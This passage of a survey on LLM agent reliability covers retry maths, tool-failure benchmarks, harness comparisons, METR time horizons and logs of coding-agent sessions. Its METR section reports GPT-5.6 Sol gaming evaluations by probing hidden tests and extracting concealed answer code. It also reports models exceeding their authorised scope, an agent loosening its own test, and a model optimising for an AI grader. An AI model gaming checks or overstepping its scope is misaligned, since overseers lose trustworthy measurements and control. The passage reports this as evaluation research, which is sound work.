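| 2 | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| 5 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

An agent that retries will answer some tasks it would otherwise have reported as failed, and some of these answers will be wrong. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f), or about 19 per cent here. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, k, but it is much higher on hard tasks. If p is only 0.05, the same checker and five attempts give a correct answer 19 per cent of the time and a wrong one 36 per cent of the time. An agent that keeps retrying tasks it rarely gets right will therefore mostly return wrong answers that the checker accepted.

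Real attempts are not independent, so retrying helps less than the formula predicts. One reason is that some tasks are harder for an agent than others. If an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest, its average is 30 per cent. With a perfect checker, five attempts raise this to 49 per cent, rather than the 83 per cent the formula predicts, because retrying doesn't help on the tasks the agent can't solve.

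Brown and colleagues showed the effect on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They let a model attempt each bug fix in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times and counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. The share of bugs fixed rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. It would have reached nearly 100 per cent if each attempt had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given bug.

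The ALFWorld retries by Oota and colleagues show the same gap. In subgoal mode, the three models solved 84, 71 and 60 per cent of tasks in a single run. Three independent attempts would have solved 99.6, 97.7 and 93.6 per cent, but with retries the models solved only 96, 90 and 81 per cent.

The checker's mistakes also repeat across attempts. The test in the invoice run would pass a duplicate invoice every time, so f is 1 for that error rather than 0.1. Adding a different kind of test, such as comparing invoice numbers, would help more than further attempts.

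### Repairing an answer or starting afresh

After a failure, an agent can keep the failed attempt in its context and repair it, or discard it and start again. Reflexion, in which an agent writes accounts of its earlier failures, made repair popular. But each repair uses model calls that could have gone to a fresh attempt. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) took these calls into account and found that the gains from repair were often small and sometimes absent. Repair worked much better when a stronger model or a person explained what was wrong, so the weak point was the model's diagnosis of its own code.

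*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment on how a failed call affects the next attempt, using very small models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Keeping a record of the failed call in the context raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure, generated by the surrounding software, removed about three quarters of this effect. However, models repeated the call most often when they retried from a clean context, with the failed attempt deleted, presumably because the same input tends to produce the same output. A retry from a clean context therefore needs some source of variety, such as random sampling or a note about what has already failed.

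*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares eight ways to recover on 30 multi-turn tasks. In some cases, repeating earlier work used less energy per goal reached than continuing from saved progress. The rollback in these tests restored the conversation and the tools' data together, so the results don't show which of the two mattered.

Better feedback often makes repair more effective, but more detail does not always help. Woo and colleagues cite one test in which error messages that listed the permitted alternatives raised a model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50. In another test, on database queries, the database's own error messages worked about as well as feedback that explained the structure of the data. Extra detail probably helps when it gives the model information it could not work out from the plain error.

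Where the feedback appears in the context matters too. Woo and colleagues tested how 13 open models respond to three kinds of error. A model should repeat the same request after a temporary server fault, correct the request after an empty parameter, and stop and tell the user after a missing permission. When given an ordinary message about a temporary fault, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases. Otherwise they gave up or tried something else, although a retry would probably have worked.

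The researchers then added a note containing the error and one sentence of advice, such as that the same call should now succeed. They kept the note's wording the same but varied its position, and in some versions they deleted the failed call. When the call was deleted, Llama models had severe trouble stopping after errors they could not fix. Keeping the call and putting the note in a new message after it avoided this problem, although that was not the best arrangement for every model. Because the note included advice, the scores measure how well a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error alone.

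### "Hell or High Water"

Sometimes an agent fails through no mistake of its own, such as when a service is down or an airline has no seats, and it has to reach the goal another way. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks where such a failure always occurs and another way always exists.

They started from Spider, a public collection of questions about databases, each paired with a query in the database language SQL that answers it. They kept the questions whose query contains a smaller query, and turned the queries into Python functions. One function answers the whole question, while others answer its parts. For example, to find the names of pupils who own a cat, an agent might call a single function that returns the names, or it might call one function for the owners' ID numbers and pass them to a second that looks up the names. Each question thus has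 at least two solutions that share no functions, and none needs more than three steps.

The test has 830 questions and 4,450 functions. The agent searches for functions by describing what it needs, reads their documentation, and writes code that calls them. In the runs with failures, the harness disables the first function the agent tries to solve the problem with. It returns a message that the function is currently unavailable and that the agent should try a different one. The researchers compare the final answer with the result of the original SQL query, so no model has to judge it.

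| Model | Correct, no failures | Correct, with failures | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 45% |

All five models lost more than a third of their correct answers. Larger models in the Llama and Qwen families generally scored higher overall, but they were no better at handling the failures.

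In 53 to 66 per cent of the failed runs, the right functions never appeared in the search results. In another 12 to 26 per cent, they appeared but the agent didn't use them. Wang and colleagues confirmed that search mattered by putting a small set of functions directly into the context. When this set held only the three functions involved in the solutions, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy from the failures. With 81 functions, its accuracy with failures fell below 40 per cent, about as low as when it had to search the full catalogue. An agent may therefore understand that it needs another approach but be unable to find one.

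In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues removed every correct function, so the right response was to give up. Llama 3.3 often did so before it ran out of turns, whereas Qwen 2.5 generally continued to the limit. In the ordinary test, runs that ended with a correct answer tended to be shorter than those that didn't.

Some of the questions were ambiguous, which could have exaggerated the effect of the failures. When no functions failed, adding hints to remove the ambiguity raised Qwen 2.5's score to 71.1 per cent but lowered Llama 3.3's to 54.2 per cent. Even with the hints, both models lost about a third of their correct answers when the first function failed. The main limitation is the age of the models tested, since the newest date from 2024 and early 2025 and none are reasoning models.

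### Later tests of recovery

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks in a simulated environment with 270 tools, and classifies tool failures by whether they are visible and how long they last. A visible failure returns an error, while a silent one returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. A temporary failure affects only the first call, while a permanent one lasts for the whole task. If a permanent failure leaves no other way to complete the task, stopping counts as success.

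Every model attempted the tasks with a standard prompt and with one that warned of possible failures and suggested ways to recover. These are the success rates for two of the nine models:

| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
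| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With a warning, Claude dealt with visible temporary failures almost as well as if nothing had gone wrong. Finding another route was still difficult, as in "Hell or High Water". Silent failures were far worse because nothing prompted the agent to retry. The warning helped a great deal with these, so part of the problem was that the models trusted their tools and did not look for errors they could have noticed. But an agent warned before every ordinary task might waste effort on results that are fine.

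Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. The six models compared also differ in their training, so size may not explain all of these gains.

Woo and colleagues also used ToolMaze to test their notes on complete tasks. The notes raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. They found no measurable gain on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, which has 24 tasks with both visible and silent failures.

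*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) separates three situations that call for different responses. In the first, the original tool still works if the agent retries. In the second, that tool is blocked and the agent must switch to an equivalent. In the third, nothing works and the agent should stop and pass the problem on. If failures are purely random, an agent that always retries may look skilful because the fault happened to disappear.

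The researchers added failures to existing tests of customer service and function calling. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and test, by up to 46.7 points. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the better models, fell from 91.2 to 71.1 per cent on telephone support. The conditions were harsh, since each call had a 40 per cent chance of a fault until the harness reached its limit. However, these random faults never hit the same tool more than twice in a row, so an agent could get past a visible error by continuing to retry, unless the tool was blocked. The published success rates leave out the third situation because the original tests give no credit for stopping.

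Chen and colleagues then gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a list of alternative tools, rules for when to retry or stop, and data on how often recovery had worked for each tool and type of error. On 402 new retail tasks with failures, this information raised the model's success rate from 20.1 to 36.9 per cent. Training the model on such failures, without giving it the information during the test, raised the rate to 26.4 per cent, and combining the two raised it to 40.8 per cent. The model scored 64.3 per cent without failures, so the combination closed less than half of the gap. The information was also unusually good, because the software updated it after every task using the benchmark's check of whether the agent had succeeded, which is seldom available in ordinary use.

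### Repeated calls and duplicated actions

Agents also repeat calls that have no chance of working. Woo and colleagues cite Loud/Quiet's finding that agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2 per cent of trials. *SciAgentGym* (2026) reports the same repetition in scientific work, mainly in weaker models that could not use the error messages to correct their calls. Training a model on examples of scientific tool use reduced its number of calls and raised its accuracy by about 7 per cent, so training can change this behaviour. A harness can also stop exact repeats with a counter, as Reflexion's did after three cycles. A counter cannot distinguish a pointless repeat from a sensible retry of an overloaded server, so the harness also needs to check the type of error.

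Some retries do damage. If the agent in the invoice run calls `post_entry` and the connection drops, the agent sees only an error, but the accounting service may already have recorded the entry. Calling the tool again would then post the amount twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests having the agent check the state of the outside system before retrying. This made agents more reliable in its experiments. A test that checks only the final state can miss the danger, because an agent may take an unsafe route and still end up with the right result.

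The service can also use a unique identifier in each request, called an idempotency key, to recognise a repeated request and record the entry only once. The agent can then retry safely even if it misunderstands the error.

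## Tests of whole systems on long tasks

A whole-task test gives an agent a goal, lets it run its complete loop, and scores the outcome. Terminal-Bench sets tasks at the command line, and OSWorld has the agent operate a desktop computer. Toolathlon's tasks span many everyday applications, while MCP Atlas requires calls to tools on MCP servers. The score depends on both the model and the harness, so comparing two agents isolates the effect of one only if the other is the same for both agents.

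### How the tests score, and who runs them

The checker is often a program that inspects the final result. SWE-bench Pro, for example, gives the agent a code repository and a reported problem. According to *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a fix counts only if it passes all the hidden tests that failed before and breaks none that already passed. In SWT-bench, the agent instead writes a test that must fail on the faulty code and pass once the known fix is applied. Such a program applies the same standard to every agent, but it misses any fault that nobody wrote a test for.

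Developers run many of the published tests themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. These times come from simulations. OpenAI also updated its Codex harness at the launch, and says the new model and harness together finish tasks on another test, Mind2Web, 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the harness.

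Developers also choose which results to publish. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, mostly show top scores similar to those of Anthropic's best models at a much lower price. On an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its most expensive setting, but the leading models tie at 62 points when Fable runs one setting lower.

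A high score on such tests does not mean an agent can replace an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although the two models in the title rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### One model on two harnesses

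Some people think a well-designed harness adds capability that even better models will continue to need. Others think elaborate harnesses make up for weaknesses that stronger models no longer have, so a simple loop will eventually work as well.

The largest recent difference between harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to find out how each game works and what its goal is. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives results for the same model on two harnesses, published on the same day. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

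| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differed in how they managed context, not in tool search. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter harness at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The best run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

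This is strong evidence that a harness can matter even for a leading model. The better harness mainly kept what the model had already worked out, using features that OpenAI had designed for its own models, and did not supply a strategy for the games. ARC Prize continues to report both scores because the Standard harness allows models from different companies to be compared under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with its maker's context management.

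ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code, where the model built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Developers therefore didn't need to build route-finding into the harness for this model.

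### How far a model gets with only a shell

mini-swe-agent is a deliberately simple harness that gives the model a command-line shell and little else. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REPOMIRAGE*, used it to run eight models on SWE-bench Verified, the bug fixes from real Python projects. They then disturbed the repositories without changing what the programs did, and ran the models again. These are the results for five of the models:

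| Model | Fixed, original | Fixed, disturbed | Files read, original | Files read, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Average of all eight | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.8 | 13.2 |

In the original repositories, changing only the model moved the score by up to 40 points. A strong model can therefore fix most of these bugs with a minimal harness. The result doesn't show whether a better harness would have helped, because every model ran in the same one.

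The disturbed repositories show that the original scores depend partly on convenient clues. Li and colleagues made three changes:

- They routed imports through a chain of four extra files, so the import line no longer showed where the code came from.
- They renamed the file that needed the fix and put similar-looking decoys near it.
- They moved fixed values out of the code into separate data files.

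All eight models did worse, although they read almost three times as many files on average. They tended to keep searching instead of starting to edit. In the original repositories, GPT-5 had opened only one file in 53.8 per cent of the cases it solved. Li and colleagues also cite a finding that advanced models can name the faulty file up to 76 per cent of the time without seeing how the repository is organised. Models may remember these public projects from training, in which case the original scores would be a poor guide to how well they handle a firm's private code. But few real repositories contain decoys and four-file import chains, so the size of the drop doesn't predict performance on ordinary code either.

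In a further test, the researchers turned the disturbances into separate tasks, such as restoring a missing link in an import chain. The average success rate across these tasks and the bugs whose fixes span several files was 25.3 per cent. Results improved when the agent first wrote a summary of the relevant parts of the repository and used it in the rest of the task, so a change to the workflow can still help where the models are weak.

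### Changing how an agent sees code

A harness also determines how a repository appears to the model. *RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the mini-swe-agent loop fixed and changed only the search interface. The agent had to find the functions that a bug fix would change. In 44 to 58 per cent of failures, it reached the right file but picked the wrong function, often because it settled on a prominent one before looking at the others.

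RepoNav groups search results by file, lists a few other functions in each file, and suggests comparing them before choosing. These are the shares of 560 problems in which the model's first five answers included every function it needed to find:

| Model | Shell only | RepoNav | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.4% | 43.4% | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.9% | 52.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 33.9% | 49.8% | 15.9 |
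| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 42.0% | 51.6% | 9.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 60.1% | 7.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5% | 63.2% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 68.9% | 6.4 |

The average rose from 44.1 to 55.7 per cent. An ordinary embedding search accounted for 4.3 points of this, and a tool for listing a file's functions for another 2.5. The remaining 4.8 points came from the way RepoNav organises results from the same search and listing tool. The three weakest models gained 16 to 19 points and the three strongest still gained 5 to 8, which supports the view that better models need less help, though they still benefit from it. The test covered only finding the function, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have fixed more bugs.

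Sepidband and colleagues tested that next step with Claude Code, a full commercial harness. They kept the harness and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed, and gave the agent one of five searchable maps of the repository. One map showed which functions call each other, and another showed which files import each other. The fifth combined the other four.

| Task | Number of tasks | Success without a map | Success with a map | Tokens with a map |
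|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty file | 152 | 71.7% | 75.7–82.9% | 25–39% fewer |
| Fixing a bug | 253 | 49.0% | 44.3–50.6% | 17–26% fewer |
| Repairing a security flaw | 166 | 28.9% | 34.3% (best map) | Fewer with the best map |
| Writing a test for a bug | 161 | 44.7% | 47.8% (best map) | More |

Every map helped the agent find faulty files. With the best map, the agent fixed only four more bugs than with no map, and with the worst it fixed twelve fewer. On security flaws, the gain was nine tasks with the best of the five maps. The researchers could identify that map only after seeing the results, so some of the gain may be chance. The maps often saved tokens but made most kinds of task take longer.

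Both views of the harness therefore have some support. Help with searching and choosing seems to matter less as models improve, and it may not help them finish more tasks. But preserving the model's earlier reasoning made a large difference to one of the strongest models available, because a model can't use information that the harness has discarded.

### METR's time horizon

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. The horizon measures human working time, and an agent may finish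 much sooner.

The method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. This gives a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of the 8-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the 2-hour tasks and a third of the 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is then only a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

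The straight line doesn't fit everywhere. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

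The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

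When METR (2026) re-estimated the performance of 14 models in January with a new set of tasks and new evaluation software, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three use the same runs and differ only in how METR counted attempts in which it had detected cheating:

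| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had run on its simple ReAct harness. In one case, the model hid code in a preliminary submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

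Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure corresponds to nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model satisfies the checker by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

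The same problem affects any loop that runs until a checker accepts the result. The earlier calculation for retries assumed that the checker accepts a fixed share of wrong answers. An agent that looks for weaknesses in the checker can raise that share, and each retry gives it another chance to find one. The agent in the invoice run could have reached "40 passed" by loosening the test it had written. A checker that the agent cannot read or change makes this harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information from tests that were meant to be hidden.

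Owners may also find cheating harder to detect than METR did, because METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR believes that the wording of the prompt and the task affects how often a model cheats, so clear rules may reduce cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

OpenAI later reported an improvement on a test it built after a July incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is OpenAI's own, modelled on an incident it already knew about, and doesn't rule out other ways of gaming a checker. thezvi complains that the later GPT-6.2 Astra aims for what an AI grader will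 rate highly, even when the user wants something else.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

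The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but have no comparable check for a good research idea.

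Data from inside AI companies also point to shorter horizons in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The October success rate was therefore 11 points lower for tasks twice as long. If each halving of task length continued to add 11 points, agents would complete half of tasks that take a person about two hours and 80 per cent of those that take about 20 minutes.

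Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a similar 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and one of nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap is partly because METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes that an expert who already knows the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

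## Records of what agents do in everyday use

In experiments and benchmarks, researchers choose the task and usually the tools. To learn what agents do on people's own projects, researchers need logs, which two public collections now provide. SWE-chat contains coding sessions, with every prompt and tool call. AIDev contains coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository that the maintainers can merge or reject.

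*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories as of September 2026. The sessions come from developers who installed a recording tool from the company Entire and agreed to publish the logs next to their code. The developers all volunteered and work in public, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection leaves out sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did, so it probably contains fewer failures than ordinary use.

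### How often agents search

Baumann and colleagues sorted the 2 million tool calls by type. These are some of the shares:

| Type of tool call | Share |
|---|---|
| Shell commands, apart from text search | 46.0% |
| Reading a file | 14.7% |
| Editing a file | 14.0% |
| Searching text in files | 7.7% |
| Starting or managing subtasks and other agents | 5.7% |
| Calling an MCP tool | 1.4% |
| Searching for tools | 0.6% |
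| Opening a skill | 0.4% |
| Searching the web or fetching a page | 0.3% |

The agent in the invoice run searched its owner's files, a tool catalogue and the open web. Coding agents mostly use the owner's files and rarely use the other two. The last row is a lower bound because agents can also fetch web pages with shell commands, which is how they usually install packages too. Skills make up 0.4 per cent of calls, but agents opened at least one in 28 per cent of Claude Code sessions.

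The experiments on tool search therefore cover a small part of what coding agents currently do. An agent with a shell can do most programming work without looking for another tool. The bookkeeper's agent, however, could reach the accounting service only through a tool from the catalogue.

### What agents read

Gao and Chen (2026) of Peking University studied this in more detail in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*. They sampled 557 sessions from the August 2026 version of SWE-chat and extracted 94,813 events, such as tool calls and reasoning steps. They identified documentation by file name and folder, and used a language model to classify unclear cases. Of the events, 3,033 (3.2 per cent) involved documentation, and 57 per cent of sessions had at least one.

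| Type of document | All documentation events | Reading and searching | Writing and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files for agents | 35.4% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| Agents' own notes and plans | 25.1% | 23.7% | 26.2% |
| Tasks and requirements | 9.9% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| Configuration | 6.8% | 12.1% | 0.7% |
| README files | 6.5% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Architecture | 4.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| API references | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

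Instruction files and agents' own notes together account for 60.5 per cent of the events, counting both reading and writing. For reading and searching alone, the share is 57.4 per cent. The sample deliberately includes extra sessions from the less common agents, and that share falls to about 50 per cent when Gao and Chen weight the agents by how common they are in the collection. The share for notes is provisional because nobody has checked the language model's labels by hand.

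The logs leave out documentation that an agent read on a website, comments inside source code, and what the model remembers from training. They also leave out most cases where an agent receives AGENTS.md or similar files, because many harnesses load these at the start of a session without a tool call.

The missing web pages matter most for API references. The sample contains only 37 events in which an agent read or searched a reference in the repository, about 0.04 per cent of all events. In Baumann and colleagues' larger collection, web searches and page fetches make up 0.3 per cent of tool calls. The first percentage is a share of events and the second a share of tool calls, but if even a quarter of the web calls were for API references, agents would have consulted more references online than in the repository. The figure of 1.3 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often agents read API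 references overall. Both datasets suggest that agents seldom look anything up outside the project, at least with tools that the logs identify.

### Reading before coding

Advice on documentation often assumes that an agent reads the reference, writes the code and then checks it. Gao and Chen tested whether the logs show this sequence. For each kind of action they calculated

lift = P(action within three events of consulting a document) / P(action within three events of any other event).

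Agents edited code within three events in 23.2 per cent of cases after consulting a document and 22.1 per cent otherwise, a lift of 1.05, where 1 would mean no difference. Adjusted for session stage, session length and agent type, the odds of a code edit were 33 per cent higher after a consultation. Because the two results disagree, Gao and Chen leave open whether edits are more likely after a consultation. Agents edited code immediately after only 3 of 1,328 document readings. More often they read another document (27 per cent) or reasoned about what they had read (25 per cent).

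Gao and Chen found that agents were less likely to run a test soon after consulting a document. Agents ran one within three events in 0.5 per cent of cases after consulting a document and 2.2 per cent otherwise, a difference that remained after adjustment. Gao and Chen also found no case in which an agent openly checked its code against a document, though an agent could make the comparison in its reasoning without the logs showing it.

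These habits fit Cipollone and colleagues' argument that an agent looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. They also limit what the experiments with supplied documentation can show, because an agent doesn't benefit from a page it doesn't open. Opening the documentation is not always enough either. Orlanski and colleagues checked a sample of cases in which agents using an agent-written library wrote more code than necessary. They attributed 64 per cent of these cases to rigid or awkward interfaces and only 14 per cent to missing features.

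No agent corrected its instruction file in the 732 runs by Mehtiyev and colleagues, but the experiment gave agents small bugs to fix and no reason to edit the instructions. In real projects, agents sometimes change these files. Of the 33,097 AIDev pull requests that Gao and Chen analysed, 692 change an AGENTS.md file and 362 change a CLAUDE.md file. The pull requests don't show whether the developer asked for the change, but in either case an agent wrote text that later agents will follow.

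Agents also tend to write documentation after code. In 83 per cent of the pull requests that changed both in separate commits (saved sets of changes), agents changed the code first. An agent that reads the documentation between those two commits would find it out of date.

### What agents do after a failure

Gao and Chen identified 2,034 failed tests, failed builds and tool errors. For each, they recorded what the agent did first in response and, where a later test or build gave a clear result, whether it had solved the problem.

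| First action | Failures | Share | Solved, where the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | 631 | 31.0% | 39 of 159 |
| Retry the same action | 404 | 19.9% | 48 of 192 |
| No recovery action soon afterwards | 318 | 15.6% | 5 of 67 |
| Edit directly | 312 | 15.3% | 45 of 160 |
| Search code | 251 | 12.3% | 17 of 73 |
| Read documentation | 109 | 5.4% | 7 of 11 |
| Ask the user | 9 | 0.4% | – |

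In the invoice run, the agent checked the library's version and then searched its documentation site. That response would be unusual in these logs, although the log analysis would not have captured the site visit.

Reading documentation has the highest success rate in the table, at 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 85 per cent), but 11 known outcomes are far too few to recommend it. The success rates for reading code, retrying, editing and searching code are all between 23 and 28 per cent, so the agent's first move barely predicts whether it will recover. Agents probably choose different moves for different failures, and the outcome is unknown for two thirds of cases.

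Woo and colleagues created the errors themselves, so they could measure whether their models retried at the right times. The logs combine sensible and pointless retries in one row, so they show that agents often retry but not how often an agent should have done something else. Plain retries often failed in the experiments, and in the logs they failed in three quarters of the cases with a known outcome.

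Gao and Chen attribute only 9.7 per cent of agents' documentation visits to a failure, and 62.5 per cent to the agent's own initiative or the needs of its current work. They looked for a cause only in the four preceding events, so some visits they count as the agent's own initiative may have had an earlier trigger.

### Libraries in pull requests

Pull requests add to session logs of what an agent tried by showing which changes it proposed to keep. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It counted new import lines, which make a library available in one file, and new dependencies, which are libraries added to the project's install list.

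| Language | Pull requests | With a new import | With a new dependency | Dependencies with a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 2.8% | 82.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 0.2% | 100% |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 6.1% | 46.9% |
| All | 26,760 | 29.5% | 1.3% | 75.0% |

Agents import a library in 29.5 per cent of their pull requests, including libraries that come with the language, and import an external library in 21.8 per cent. These figures exclude changes that use a library the file had already imported, so agents use libraries in more than 29.5 per cent of their changes. They seldom add a new library to a project.

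The low figure for Go probably reflects one project rather than the language. Gao and Chen report that one repository supplies 8,911 pull requests in the same AIDev collection. Go is the only language in the table with that many, and the languages that Twist and Zhang left out have fewer than 7,000 combined, so that repository must account for nearly nine tenths of the Go pull requests. Without Go, about 40 per cent of pull requests have a new import and 2 per cent have a new dependency.

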